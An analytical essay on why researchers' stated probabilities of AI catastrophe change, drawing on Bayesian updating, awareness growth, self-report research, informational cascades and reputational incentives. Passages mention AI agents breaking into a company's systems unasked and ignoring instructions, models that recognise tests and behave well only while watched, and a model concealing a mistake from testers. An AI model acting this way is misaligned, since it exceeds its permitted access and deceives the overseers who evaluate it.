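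Carlsmith describes a conflict between his head and his gut. He had followed the research on how models improve with scale and expected rapid progress. Yet when he first used one of the language models of early 2023, he had a gut reaction as if to a "fire alarm". Soon afterwards he opened a paper in which researchers had placed 25 AI characters in a simulated town, and he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. He had long thought such experiments very likely, and a friend had predicted much the same months earlier. He concludes that his gut feelings had not reflected information he already had.

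Carlsmith's account of how expected evidence can still feel like news is believable, but it is one person's account, and he doesn't give his probabilities before and after these reactions. He allows that some of his growing worry may have been a sound response to evidence. He also remarks that a long-feared capability can seem less frightening when it arrives in an ordinary world than it did in imagination.

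He also mentions explanations that require no mistake about the model. Other evidence may have built up without her noticing, such as growing agreement from people outside the field. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, so their answers depend on which parts they are thinking about that day. A researcher who had just used a new model would then give more weight to the arguments it brought to mind, and might give them less weight a month later.

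*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A model that performs about as well as forecasters predicted is a weak signal, so the same tendency could produce too large a jump in researchers' estimates. The evidence did not concern AI catastrophe, where nobody knows how much a given piece of news should change an estimate.

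### Possibilities that were not on the list

The derivation of the expected-update rule assumed that the researcher could list every possible piece of news in advance. She can't list news about a failure mode she has never thought of. Awareness growth means considering a possibility for the first time, rather than learning more about one already considered.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) developed a theory of how beliefs should change when people become aware of possibilities they had not considered. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities and shifts their probability to the rest. In awareness growth, the list of possibilities gets longer. In one of their examples, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off their patients, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls.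 The doctors knew about the bowls and about yellow fever, but had not thought of a link between them. Likewise, a researcher can know about a training method and worry about extinction for years before anyone explains how the method could cause it.

Ordinary updating is no help with a possibility that had zero probability, because multiplying zero by any amount still gives zero. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion to their size, so the old ones keep their ratios to each other. Suppose a researcher gives doom 10% and safety 90%, then hears of a new route to doom and gives it 5%. The old possibilities must now share 95%:

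*doom by the old routes: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5*

*safety: 0.95 × 90 = 85.5*

*doom by the new route: 5*

Her p(doom) is now 14.5%, although safety is still nine times as likely as doom by the old routes. But the rule doesn't determine the 5% she gave the new route. Her p(doom) would be 10.9% if she had given that route 1%, and 28% if she had given it 20%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their model is "silent about the absolute levels" of these probabilities, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't fix a person's starting probabilities either. This is a fair defence of the theory, but how much her p(doom) rises still depends on a number that her earlier beliefs didn't determine.

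Her p(doom) need not have risen. She may have kept part of the original 10% for dangers that nobody had yet described, and the new failure mode may be one of them. She would then move 5% out of that reserve and stay at 10%. Karni and Vierø's theory includes a similar case, where people discover a new course of action and each old possibility splits into finer ones whose probabilities add up to the old total. An analyst can't tell whether a newly named danger should raise someone's p(doom) without knowing what the old figure included, and few people say. A researcher can also become aware of a new route to safety. If she gives that route 5%, her p(doom) falls from 10% to 9.5%.

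The old ratios may not survive either. Suppose 30 of the 90 points for safety rested on developers catching dangerous systems by testing them, and the new failure mode is that AI systems can recognise tests and behave well only while they last. The discovery then undermines an old reason for feeling safe as well as adding a danger. Karni worked with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) on a more general theory, in which a discovery can rule out possibilities that a person had previously taken seriously. If this one rules out all 30 points, and the remaining 10 for doom and 60 for safety keep their ratio while giving up 5% to the new route, her p(doom) becomes:

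*0.95 × 100 × 10/70 + 5 ≈ 18.6*

The same discovery, with the same 5% for the new route, now adds 8.6 points instead of 4.5.

The expected-update rule doesn't straightforwardly apply to such changes. The news that raised her estimate from 10% to 14.5% was not among the possibilities she could have averaged over beforehand, so the rise doesn't mean she broke the rule. For the same reason, the 1/*x* bound can't show that the rise was too large. Marcus might have a similar defence. His estimate went from vanishingly small to "maybe 3%" after he considered what one reckless and powerful person could do with AI. If his earlier credence had been 0.1%, the bound would have allowed at most a one-in-30 chance of reaching 3%. The defence works only if the scenario was new to him. If he had already been aware of it and given it little weight, the ordinary rule applies.

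People can still expect to learn of things they can't now imagine, and Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to cover this. If a researcher notices that newly described dangers have raised her estimate every year, she has some reason to expect another rise, and therefore to raise her estimate now. It is difficult to work out by how much, because she would need the probability of doom given a discovery whose content she doesn't know.

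Awareness growth is also a convenient excuse. Anyone whose estimate has jumped can claim to have come across a new consideration, and comparing the old and new estimates can't disprove it. Earlier writing in which they discuss the danger would be evidence against the claim. Finding no such writing would be weaker evidence for it, since people consider many things they never write about.

### A test for too much movement

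A single jump in a forecast rarely shows that someone has reasoned badly, because unlikely news sometimes arrives. With many forecasts, analysts can check whether people change their minds more than they should. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a test for this that does not require knowing what evidence the forecasters saw.

The test compares movement with uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability over time. Uncertainty is *p × (1 − p)*, which is greatest when the probability *p* is 50% and zero when the person is certain. If a forecaster follows the expected-update rule, her movement should on average equal the reduction in her uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, forgetting earlier evidence, or giving noisy answers.

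Carlsmith's example shows the equality. The person at 42% has an 80% chance of moving to 50% and a 20% chance of moving to 10%:

*expected movement = 0.80 × 0.08² + 0.20 × 0.32² = 0.0256*

*expected reduction in uncertainty = 0.42 × 0.58 − (0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.0256*

In general, if a credence moves from *p* to *p′*, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty comes to:

*(2p − 1) × (p − p′)*

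She knows *p* today, and the average of *p′* is *p*, so the average of the whole expression is zero.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise their forecasts freely. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. Random error in the answers also produces excess movement, but it could explain all of it only if the errors had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when a forecaster was at 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Excess movement also seems to be partly a personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between their excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71.

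The test would be much harder to apply to p(doom) alone. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only where total movement is at least 3, and a rise from 5% to 15% adds 0.01, so an analyst would need about 300 such rises. The bigger problem is that everyone is forecasting the same event. Suppose 1,000 researchers at 5% all think there is a one-in-three chance that some piece of news will arrive. They would move to 15% if it did and to zero if it didn't, which satisfies the expected-update rule. If the news arrives, all 1,000 rise together and the test result would show large excess movement, even though nobody has made a mistake. With 291 separate events, surprises in one direction can offset surprises in the other.

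An analyst could make better use of the test by applying it to the same people's forecasts on many other questions about AI, such as when models will reach particular scores or whether a government will pass a law. If a researcher's forecasts on those questions moved far more than her growing certainty justified, the analyst would have some reason to suspect that her p(doom) had also moved too much. This evidence would still be indirect, since she may think more or less carefully about extinction than about test scores.

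As Augenblick and Rabin point out, their test can show that people have departed from Bayesian updating and by how much, but not how. Overreaction to new evidence and neglect of old evidence both produce excess movement, and awareness growth can too. The researcher who went from 10% to 14.5% after hearing of a new failure mode moved away from certainty, so the test would count her rise as excess. Passing the test doesn't prove that someone reasons well, either. A person who ignores every warning about AI would pass, because her estimate shows no movement and no reduction in uncertainty.

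### Several causes in the same few weeks

The cases so far involve one piece of news per researcher, but in the spring of 2023, four events that could have raised estimates came within eleven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. Later that month, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton's departure from Google became public at the start of May, and he began to speak openly about the dangers of AI. At the end of May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

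If a researcher gave 5% in February and 15% in June, those two estimates don't show how much each of the four events contributed to the increase. GPT-4 could account for all ten points, or for two. The AI Impacts surveys are even less help, because all four events fell between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Asking people every week would narrow the possibilities, but only if they reacted promptly. Someone might use GPT-4 in March, think about it for two months, and raise her estimate in the week of the extinction statement.

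The expected-update rule helps identify which events could have justified a large change. Many researchers expected a model like GPT-4, so its release alone gave them little reason to change their estimates much. Fewer probably expected Hinton to leave Google and warn about AI, but expert alarm can also be foreseeable. Carlsmith imagines sceptics who keep their estimates very low until the argument appears in a respected academic journal. If such a sceptic thinks publication has a 10% chance and would then raise her estimate to 1%, her estimate should already be at least 0.1%. However, the rule only describes how a coherent person should have responded to each event, and people may have reacted most to whichever event they found most vivid.

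Differences in exposure could help separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of the letters. Some researchers used GPT-4 and paid no attention to the letters, while others read the letters and never tried the model. If only those who had used GPT-4 became more worried, that would suggest the model was the cause. However, people who were already becoming worried may have sought out both. The events were also connected, since one letter used GPT-4 as its reference point and might not have appeared that month without it.

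A single episode can also combine a new capability with a failure mode. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's agents could get into a real company's systems, and it also showed a failure of control, because OpenAI had not intended it. The launch of Grok 4 in 2025 likewise combined a new model with a failure of control, and Marcus's new figure alone would not have shown which worried him more.

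As with arrival dates and danger, a model's strength and whether it stays within its limits may matter mainly in combination. Suppose a researcher would estimate the chance of catastrophe at 10% after seeing a weak model stay within its limits and 12% after seeing a weak model break them. For a strong model, the estimates would be 20% and 40%. Breaking the limits then raises the estimate by two percentage points if the model is weak and by 20 if it is strong.

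The agents' capability may also have made the failure visible. A weak agent that tries to break into a company will probably not succeed, and its developer may never notice the attempt. If the agents had been less capable, the researcher might therefore have had no evidence of the failure either. An experimenter could separate the effects of capability and failure by randomly assigning readers to one of two accounts of a break-in, one in which the developer asked the agents to break in and they succeeded, and another in which they tried unasked and did not succeed. Researchers who had followed the real incident would already know that agents had broken in unasked, so their answers might reveal little about how they had first reacted.

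## What people say about their own reasons

When a researcher explains after the fact why she raised her p(doom), her account alone leaves out most of what an analyst would need to check it, even if she is sincere and knows her own thinking better than anyone else does. Suppose she says she went from about 5% last year to 15% now because a new model can carry out long plans without help. She may not have written down an estimate last year, in which case the 5% comes from memory. Nobody held the question fixed, so she may have meant extinction then and loss of control now. She doesn't say how much each of her reasons counted. And unless someone asks her again later, nobody will learn whether she still gives the same explanation, or whether her estimate falls if the model turns out to plan badly.

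Her answer can go wrong in three ways. She may misremember her old estimate. If she actually thought 12% last year, most of the rise she is explaining never happened. She may be right about the size of the rise but wrong about its cause, which might have been a long conversation with a worried colleague. Or she may give the best arguments for 15% instead of explaining how she came to it. If she already accepted those arguments last year, they explain none of the change, however good they are.

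### Remembering the old estimate

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973) on how well people remember their earlier opinions. High school students gave their views on 30 social issues, including busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, the experimenters put some of them into discussion groups. In each group, three students agreed about busing and a fourth, secretly working for the experimenters, argued persistently against them. Students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it turned against it.

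Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, warning that the answers would be checked against the first questionnaire. A comparison group remembered accurately. The former supporters of busing recalled, on average, having opposed it, and more strongly than the original opponents recalled opposing it. No student reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

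If a researcher's memory works in the same way, the old estimate she recalls will lie closer to her new one than it should:

*recalled estimate = old estimate + k × (new estimate − old estimate)*

A researcher whose estimate rose from 5% to 15% may remember her old estimate as closer to her new one than it was. If her memory shifts 40% of the way, she will recall 9% and report a rise of six percentage points instead of ten. If it shifts all the way, she will report no change, and nobody will think to ask what caused it. Accounts based on memory may therefore understate how much people's estimates move, and miss some of the people whose estimates moved most.

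The distortion may be smaller for someone who has worked on AI risk for years. In *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, Wood (1982) mentions a similar finding, that people who have just changed their attitudes remember their old ones as much like their new ones. She suggests that the lasting influence of an attitude formed from passing cues presumably depends on how easily the person can recall their initial attitude and the information behind it. A researcher who has published and defended an estimate can probably recall both more easily than a student who once marked a position on a scale, but many people have only mentioned their p(doom) once or twice in conversation.

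### Identifying the cause

People can also misidentify a cause seconds after it has affected them. Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and when interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

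Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by judging which causes would plausibly lead to it, rather than by observing the mental process that produced it. For example, the weave of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. These judgements are often right, because plausible causes are often the real ones, but they feel like introspection even when they are wrong.

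In another experiment they report, sixty students gave numerical estimates of how other students had behaved on average in three psychology studies. Some of them first learned how one "randomly chosen" participant had behaved. That figure strongly influenced the estimates for some of the studies and had no effect on the estimates for others, yet the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree every time. A researcher who has recently seen somebody else's p(doom) may be no better at telling how much it affected her own.

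A third experiment compared people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders. Women read a long file about an applicant for a crisis counsellor job and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, to measure how each one affected the ratings. They then asked the women how each detail had affected them. For ratings of intelligence, the women's answers correlated at 0.94 with the measured effects. For the other three qualities, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14. People who had never seen the file, and only guessed how such details would affect them, were about as accurate as the women on all four qualities.

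Critics later reanalysed these data and concluded that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. But the comparison with outsiders is still useful for judging an explanation of a change in p(doom). If a researcher says that a powerful new model worried her, a colleague could have guessed that without asking. Her explanation may be true, but it is little evidence that she drew on more than common ideas about what worries people.

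The stocking experiment can't show which of the 52 people the position influenced, because some would have picked the pair on the right wherever it lay. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected instead.

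Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26%. Most of the others explained a choice they hadn't made, and independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants praised features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as a smile when the woman in front of them looked solemn, so their explanations still included part of the true reason.

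*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. A similar study of p(doom) could show a researcher a false record of her answer from last year and ask her to explain why her current answer is different. If she fluently explained a rise that never happened, her fluent explanations of real rises would be weaker evidence of what caused them. The result for faces already gives some reason not to trust an account of a changed estimate just because it is confident and detailed.

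### From stockings to probabilities

Choosing stockings is very different from estimating the chance of extinction. The four pairs were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason for their choice to find, and they had no cause to think hard about the answer. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking experiment as proof that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

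A researcher who has considered AI risk for years has discussed her reasons with colleagues and perhaps published them. She is far more likely to know which arguments persuaded her than a shopper is to know why he chose a product. But people can still misremember their earlier views on subjects they care about, as the students did with busing, a serious public controversy. A researcher who has explained her change of mind at ten conferences may also be remembering her explanation rather than what changed her mind.

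Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) defends some kinds of self-report and explains why others fail. In their model, people can report information while they are attending to it, and can often recall some of it shortly afterwards. Errors arise when people are asked about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer. The shoppers presumably paid no attention to left and right, so they could only guess when asked about position. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem reports what is on her mind at that moment, which is much better evidence of how she solved it.

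They also prefer specific reports to general ones. Someone who says she solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals could be describing how people usually solve problems, but if she immediately names the goals, and they fit the other evidence of what she did, she is probably remembering them. Similarly, a researcher might say only that AI progress had worried her, or she might say that she saw a model conceal a mistake while she was testing it in March, and that evening gave up her assumption that testers would catch such behaviour. The second account could still be wrong about how much her estimate rose that evening, but its details could be checked against her test logs and messages.

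Thinking aloud suits tasks that take minutes, whereas a researcher's p(doom) may shift over months, and much of that shift may happen while she isn't thinking about the number. Asking for more precision can also change the thinking being reported. According to Ericsson and Simon, putting thoughts into words does this only when the instructions demand information that the person would not otherwise attend to. A request to divide a ten-point increase among four reasons demands such information, so the researcher may be working out her four numbers for the first time.

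Experts sometimes know roughly how much weight they give to evidence. In the research that Nisbett and Wilson review, the weights that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said they used corresponded at least somewhat to the weights that best predicted their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to the explicit rules these professions teach about which facts should matter and by how much. Almost nobody learns such rules for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

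They also expect self-reports to be most accurate when the real cause comes easily to mind, seems plausible, and has few plausible alternatives. Recent AI news provides many plausible alternatives. People also tend to look for causes as large as the effects they are explaining, so a researcher whose estimate has tripled will probably think of a famous model or a major incident before she thinks of a change in how she read the question. People seldom cite things that didn't happen, though a year in which governments did nothing about AI might worry someone as much as any new model.

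### Three accounts of a change

In *My AI vibes are shifting*, posted on LessWrong in September 2025, Nathan Young wrote that his probability of doom had fallen from 5% to "like 1%" over about two years. The post documents the new figure and the reasons he gave at the time, but it links to no earlier statement of the 5%, so readers have to treat that number as recollection. Young also doesn't define doom, and a commenter asked what he expected to happen in the remaining 95% to 99% of cases.

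He lists eleven considerations in rough order of importance. Five point to less risk, three to more, and three could go either way. His estimate fell from 5% to 1%, which moves the odds of doom from 19 to 1 against to 99 to 1 against, a cut by a factor of about five. If the eight considerations with a clear direction were equally strong, the three pointing to more risk would cancel three of those pointing to less, and each of the remaining two would have to cut the odds by more than half. The eight were presumably not equally strong, but he gives no weights.

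Some of his considerations also can't explain a change by themselves. One reason he gives for less risk is that people have often predicted the end of humanity and almost always reasoned badly. That was just as true two years earlier, so it could have lowered his estimate only if he had since learned it or come to take it more seriously. The growing public dislike of AI is a better candidate because it was new, but the post doesn't show what his estimate would have been had the public stayed friendly. He describes the post as a step towards a more robust calculation. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* is better placed to explain a change because its writer had answered the same list of questions a year earlier, but even it attributes part of one shift to "vibes".

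People's reasons for changing their estimates may not even show whether the estimates rose or fell, as a forum exchange about the public warnings of 2023 illustrates. One commenter, who said their p(doom) was much less stable than their timelines, had become somewhat more hopeful. They credited the warnings from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as a better public reception than they had expected, AI companies' statements about extinction and regulation, and some progress in understanding what happens inside models. They gave no weight to companies rushing into AI, because they had expected it. Another commenter agreed that events were going better than they had expected, but thought their own p(doom) had risen. They reasoned that the best futures, in which progress stalled or humanity handled the danger especially well, had become less likely too. The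 first commenter replied that they had thought those futures very unlikely since 2021.

Both responses can be coherent, as invented numbers show. Suppose doom has a 5% chance in the best futures, 60% in middling ones and 95% in the worst. Someone who gives these futures 30%, 60% and 10% starts at 47%. Someone who has already ruled out the best futures, and keeps the other two in the same ratio, starts at 65%:

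*0.30 × 5 + 0.60 × 60 + 0.10 × 95 = 47*

*(0.60 × 60 + 0.10 × 95) / 0.70 = 65*

If the news then rules out both the best and the worst futures, both estimates move to 60%, one rising by 13 points and the other falling by five.

In the exchange, each commenter gave their reasons soon after the events. The first commenter's claim to have expected the corporate race can be partly checked, because they had earlier written a scenario of AI development and could compare events with it. Their statement about what they believed in 2021 is a recollection, unless they wrote that down too. Neither commenter gave a figure from before or after the warnings, and nobody knows what either would have thought if Hinton had kept quiet.

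The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents prompted *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who works for an AI safety organisation. The writer recalls a previous p(doom) of 5% to 15%, held "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", and gives no new number. They now regard serious loss of control as the default unless society responds, but think society will probably manage to change course. That suggests a substantial risk, but readers can't calculate how much the estimate changed, partly because the old p(doom) may not have referred to serious loss of control.

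The writer says the incident was vivid enough to remove their feeling that nothing so extreme could happen. Carlsmith reported a similar gap between what he believed and what felt real. But the writer's post also mentions several other possible causes. The writer thought the agents had ignored explicit instructions, was shocked by how OpenAI handled the affair, had come to take much shorter timelines seriously, and saw that most of society was still not reacting. They had also been trying to think through their own views, which might have changed their estimate even without the incident.

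The writer remembers scoffing at the idea that an AI system under evaluation would decide to escape, while working on a video about a book that took the idea seriously. The later incident closely resembled that idea, which makes the account more convincing than a general statement of alarm. Drafts or messages from the making of the video might show whether the writer was really so dismissive at the time. But even perfect records wouldn't show how the writer would have reacted to a dry summary of the same facts, which we would need to know to separate the effect of vividness from the effect of the evidence.

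### What a self-report can establish

Self-reports can reveal reasons that an outsider would not have guessed. Without Marcus's own account, an analyst would probably not have connected his higher estimate with a remark by Musk. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have private knowledge of their own history, what they were paying attention to and what they intended, and that this sometimes lets them explain their behaviour better than an observer could. An unusual reason is more informative than a predictable one because it is less likely to be a stock explanation.

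Researchers can also say how they interpreted the question. If a researcher reports that she was thinking of extinction last year and of any permanent loss of control this year, an analyst has evidence that her two estimates were about different outcomes, which the figures alone could not show. She may misremember what she had in mind last year, but without her account the analyst would have to guess.

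Even arguments that didn't cause a change may help predict the next one. If a researcher now bases her 15% estimate of catastrophe on the claim that testers can't detect deceptive models, good evidence that testers can detect them should lower her estimate, whatever first raised it. If such evidence appears and her estimate doesn't change, that is a reason to doubt that it depended on the claim.

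Self-reports can also rule causes out, though some denials are stronger evidence than others. A researcher who had never heard of the 2023 extinction statement can't have raised her estimate because she read it. It might still have influenced her through colleagues who read it and became more worried, or she might have seen it and forgotten. But people are better judges of what they knew than of what influenced them, so her claim that she never heard of the statement is much stronger evidence than a claim that she read it and it made no difference. The shoppers, for example, could see where the stockings lay but were sure that the position hadn't affected their choice.

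## Other people's opinions and the incentives to speak

A researcher who never read the 2023 extinction statement might still have raised her stated p(doom) because colleagues who had read it seemed worried. She may have learned from their worry, reasoning that capable people who are alarmed probably know something she doesn't. She may have conformed, adopting their view without asking whether they were well informed. Or she may still believe the probability is 5% but say 15% because 5% would sound complacent.

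Suppose a researcher's stated estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe rises from 5% to 15% because her colleagues are alarmed. She may have learned from them, conformed to them, or changed only what she says. Her stated estimate is the same in all three cases, so we can tell them apart only when something else changes. If she learned from her colleagues, her estimate should fall when she finds out that they had all relied on the same faulty experiment. If she conformed, that discovery may affect her estimate less than moving to a department where nobody worries. If she changed only what she says, she should still answer 5% on an anonymous questionnaire.

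### When agreement adds no evidence

Learning from other people can mislead a whole field even when everyone in it is honest and reasons well. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe how this happens through an informational cascade, which begins when a person does best to follow those who went before her, regardless of her own information.

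Suppose researchers announce, one after another, whether they think a new training method is dangerous. At the start, the method is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each researcher has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. Each also hears the earlier verdicts, but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who still finds danger and safety equally likely tosses a coin.

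Maya speaks first. Her evidence suggests danger and she says so, which moves the odds of danger from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. Tom speaks next and also says "dangerous". His verdict is weaker evidence than Maya's, because his own evidence might have suggested safety, in which case it would have balanced hers and he would have tossed a coin. The chance that he says "dangerous" after Maya has done so is:

*if the method is dangerous: 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6*

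*if the method is safe: 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3*

The ratio of these chances is 5 to 4, so his verdict raises the odds from 2 to 1 to 5 to 2. Now it is Priya's turn, and her evidence suggests safety. That halves the odds:

*2 × 5/4 × 1/2 = 5/4*

Priya should still say "dangerous", because the odds of danger are 5 to 4. She would have said the same if her evidence had suggested danger, so listeners can't learn from her verdict what she found. Everyone after her is in the same position. After ten researchers in a row have said "dangerous", the odds are still only 5 to 2, a probability of about 71%. A listener who treated the ten verdicts as independent, each doubling the odds, would calculate odds of 1,024 to 1.

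With evidence of this quality, the formulas in Bikhchandani and colleagues imply that the researchers will settle on the wrong answer 29% of the time. A researcher working alone would be wrong 33% of the time. If 101 researchers pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Cascades also break easily. If somebody publishes a test that suggests safety and is as informative as one researcher's private evidence, the odds of danger fall to 5 to 4. The next researcher whose own evidence suggests safety will then say "safe", and others may follow. An observer who sees a settled opinion collapse after a minor result might conclude that the result was strong evidence, when the opinion had rested on only two people's evidence. The size of a shift in stated opinion is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence that caused it.

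The model fits signatures on open letters better than it fits stated probabilities, because Maya, Tom and Priya could say only "dangerous" or "safe". If they had stated probabilities, Maya would have said 67% and Tom, if his evidence agreed with hers, 80%. Priya would then have said 67% if her evidence suggested safety and 89% if it suggested danger, so listeners could have worked out what her evidence suggested. A p(doom) carries more information than a signature, so it should be less prone to cascades, provided that people state it precisely and listeners know whose opinions it already includes.

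People seldom explain how much of their estimate comes from other people's opinions. The blogger Scott Alexander did so in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, written when the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of its 2022 tournament. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, while the median expert in the tournament gave 3% and the median superforecaster about 0.4%. After seeing these forecasts he lowered his figure to "more like 20 - 25%", although no AI system had become safer in the meantime. The change is equivalent to giving the experts' 3% a weight of between 27% and 43%. He would have moved further, but a participant's account of the discussions left him unimpressed by the sceptics' arguments.

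Alexander also saw that doing this in public could lead to double counting. If he lowers his number out of respect for the forecasters, and a reader then lowers hers out of respect for both him and the forecasters, she has counted the forecasters twice. As one possible remedy, he considered acting on the blended figure but keeping the unblended one intact so that other people can learn from it. A survey could ask for both. If a respondent's blended figure rose from 5% to 15% while her unblended figure stayed at 5%, the cause would probably be other people's opinions, provided she could tell the two figures apart.

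### Forecasting for an audience

Forecasters may also consider how an estimate will make them look. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses forecasters who want an audience to think they are well informed. Each forecaster knows the general expectation and has some private information, and the audience later sees the outcome.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, but one economist's private data point to 6%. If she trusts the two equally, her honest forecast is 4%. An audience that expects honesty will work backwards from 4% to the 6% in her data, and will think poorly of her data if growth turns out to be far from 6%. Her own best guess is that growth will be 4%, so she would prefer the audience to believe that her data had pointed to 4%. To give that impression she has to forecast 3%:

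*(4 + 2) / 2 = 3*

A forecaster's concern for her reputation pulls her forecast towards what everyone already thought. An audience that understands this will stop taking forecasts at face value. In the stable outcome that Ottaviani and Sørensen derive, forecasts no longer lean towards the general expectation, but they are less precise than honest ones. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), an earlier version of the idea, has a starker result. An expert who wants to seem well informed can credibly convey the direction of her information but not its strength. If that held for p(doom), listeners could learn from a researcher's number only whether she was more or less worried than most people. That is little more than a verdict of "dangerous" or "safe", so cascades would again be a threat.

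Other rewards encourage forecasters to differ from one another. In a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins, a bold forecast is less likely to be right, but a forecaster who makes one and is right shares the prize with fewer rivals. Forecasters in such a contest therefore have an incentive to exaggerate their private information. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of real forecasters whose errors are better explained by this incentive than by a pull towards consensus. So we can't tell which way a forecast leans just from knowing that the forecaster cares about her reputation.

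The audience in Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model can check a forecast against the outcome, but an audience can't do this with a p(doom). After extinction, nobody would be left to credit a researcher who predicted it, and survival wouldn't show that 10% was too high. Her reputation probably depends more on whether her estimate seems sensible to people now, which varies between communities. The model also leaves out forecasters who want to influence decisions or the outcome, and many people publish a p(doom) as a warning.

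*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of such reputational incentives by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. This is mildly reassuring, given how uncertain everyone is about AI. But the people who judged the reports in that experiment could compare them with what happened, which nobody can yet do for estimates of AI catastrophe.

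### Private beliefs and public numbers

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for publicly misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. People can misrepresent their beliefs in the same way. If enough of them do, a small event can greatly change what people say without changing their beliefs.

Suppose ten researchers in a department all privately estimate a 15% chance of AI catastrophe but say 5%, because 15% would sound alarmist. They differ in how many colleagues must speak frankly before they will. One needs none, another needs one, a third needs two, and so on up to nine. Once the first says 15%, the others follow in turn, and the department's average stated estimate rises from 5% to 15%. If the researcher who needed one frank colleague instead needs two, nobody follows the first and the average rises only to 6%, even though everyone's private estimate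 stays at 15% in both cases.

From outside, this looks like a cascade, but the private beliefs differ. In a cascade, Priya thinks danger is more likely than safety because she has learned from Maya and Tom, whereas nobody in the department has learned anything. Anonymous surveys before and after would distinguish the two cases. The department's average would be 15% both times, while in a cascade people's anonymous answers would change along with their public ones.

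People occasionally admit that a public forecast was insincere. In an excerpt published by Edge, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, recalls the political commentator Dick Morris predicting on Fox News that the presidential candidate Mitt Romney would surge. Morris later explained that he had known the campaign was failing and wanted to encourage his own side. Tetlock calls this an extreme case. It is also unusual because the evidence of Morris's motive comes from Morris himself. No such evidence exists for most public statements about AI, so an observer can only list the pressures that might have applied.

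Those pressures can push stated estimates up or down. The table lists possibilities and is not evidence that anyone has changed a stated estimate in response to such pressures.

| Incentive | How it could raise a stated p(doom) | How it could lower one |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Reporters quote a startling number | Reporters also want a sceptic to answer it |
| Funding | Grants for safety research depend on there being a danger | Investors in AI products may prefer reassurance |
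| Standing in a community | Worried colleagues may think a low number complacent | Unworried colleagues may think a high number alarmist |
| Employment | A safety organisation may favour applicants who share its concern | An employee may hesitate to condemn her company's product |
| Share value | A product that could end the world sounds powerful | A dangerous product invites lawsuits and restrictions |
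| Regulation | A high number supports strict rules | A low number supports leaving companies alone |
| Consistency | Someone who has warned for years may not want to retreat | Someone who has dismissed the danger for years may not want to either |

A single fact about a person can give her reasons both to overstate her estimate and to understate it. An employee with shares in an AI company might gain if her warning makes the company's models sound powerful, and lose if it brings regulation. An analyst who doesn't know which outcome she expects can't say which effect her shares would have.

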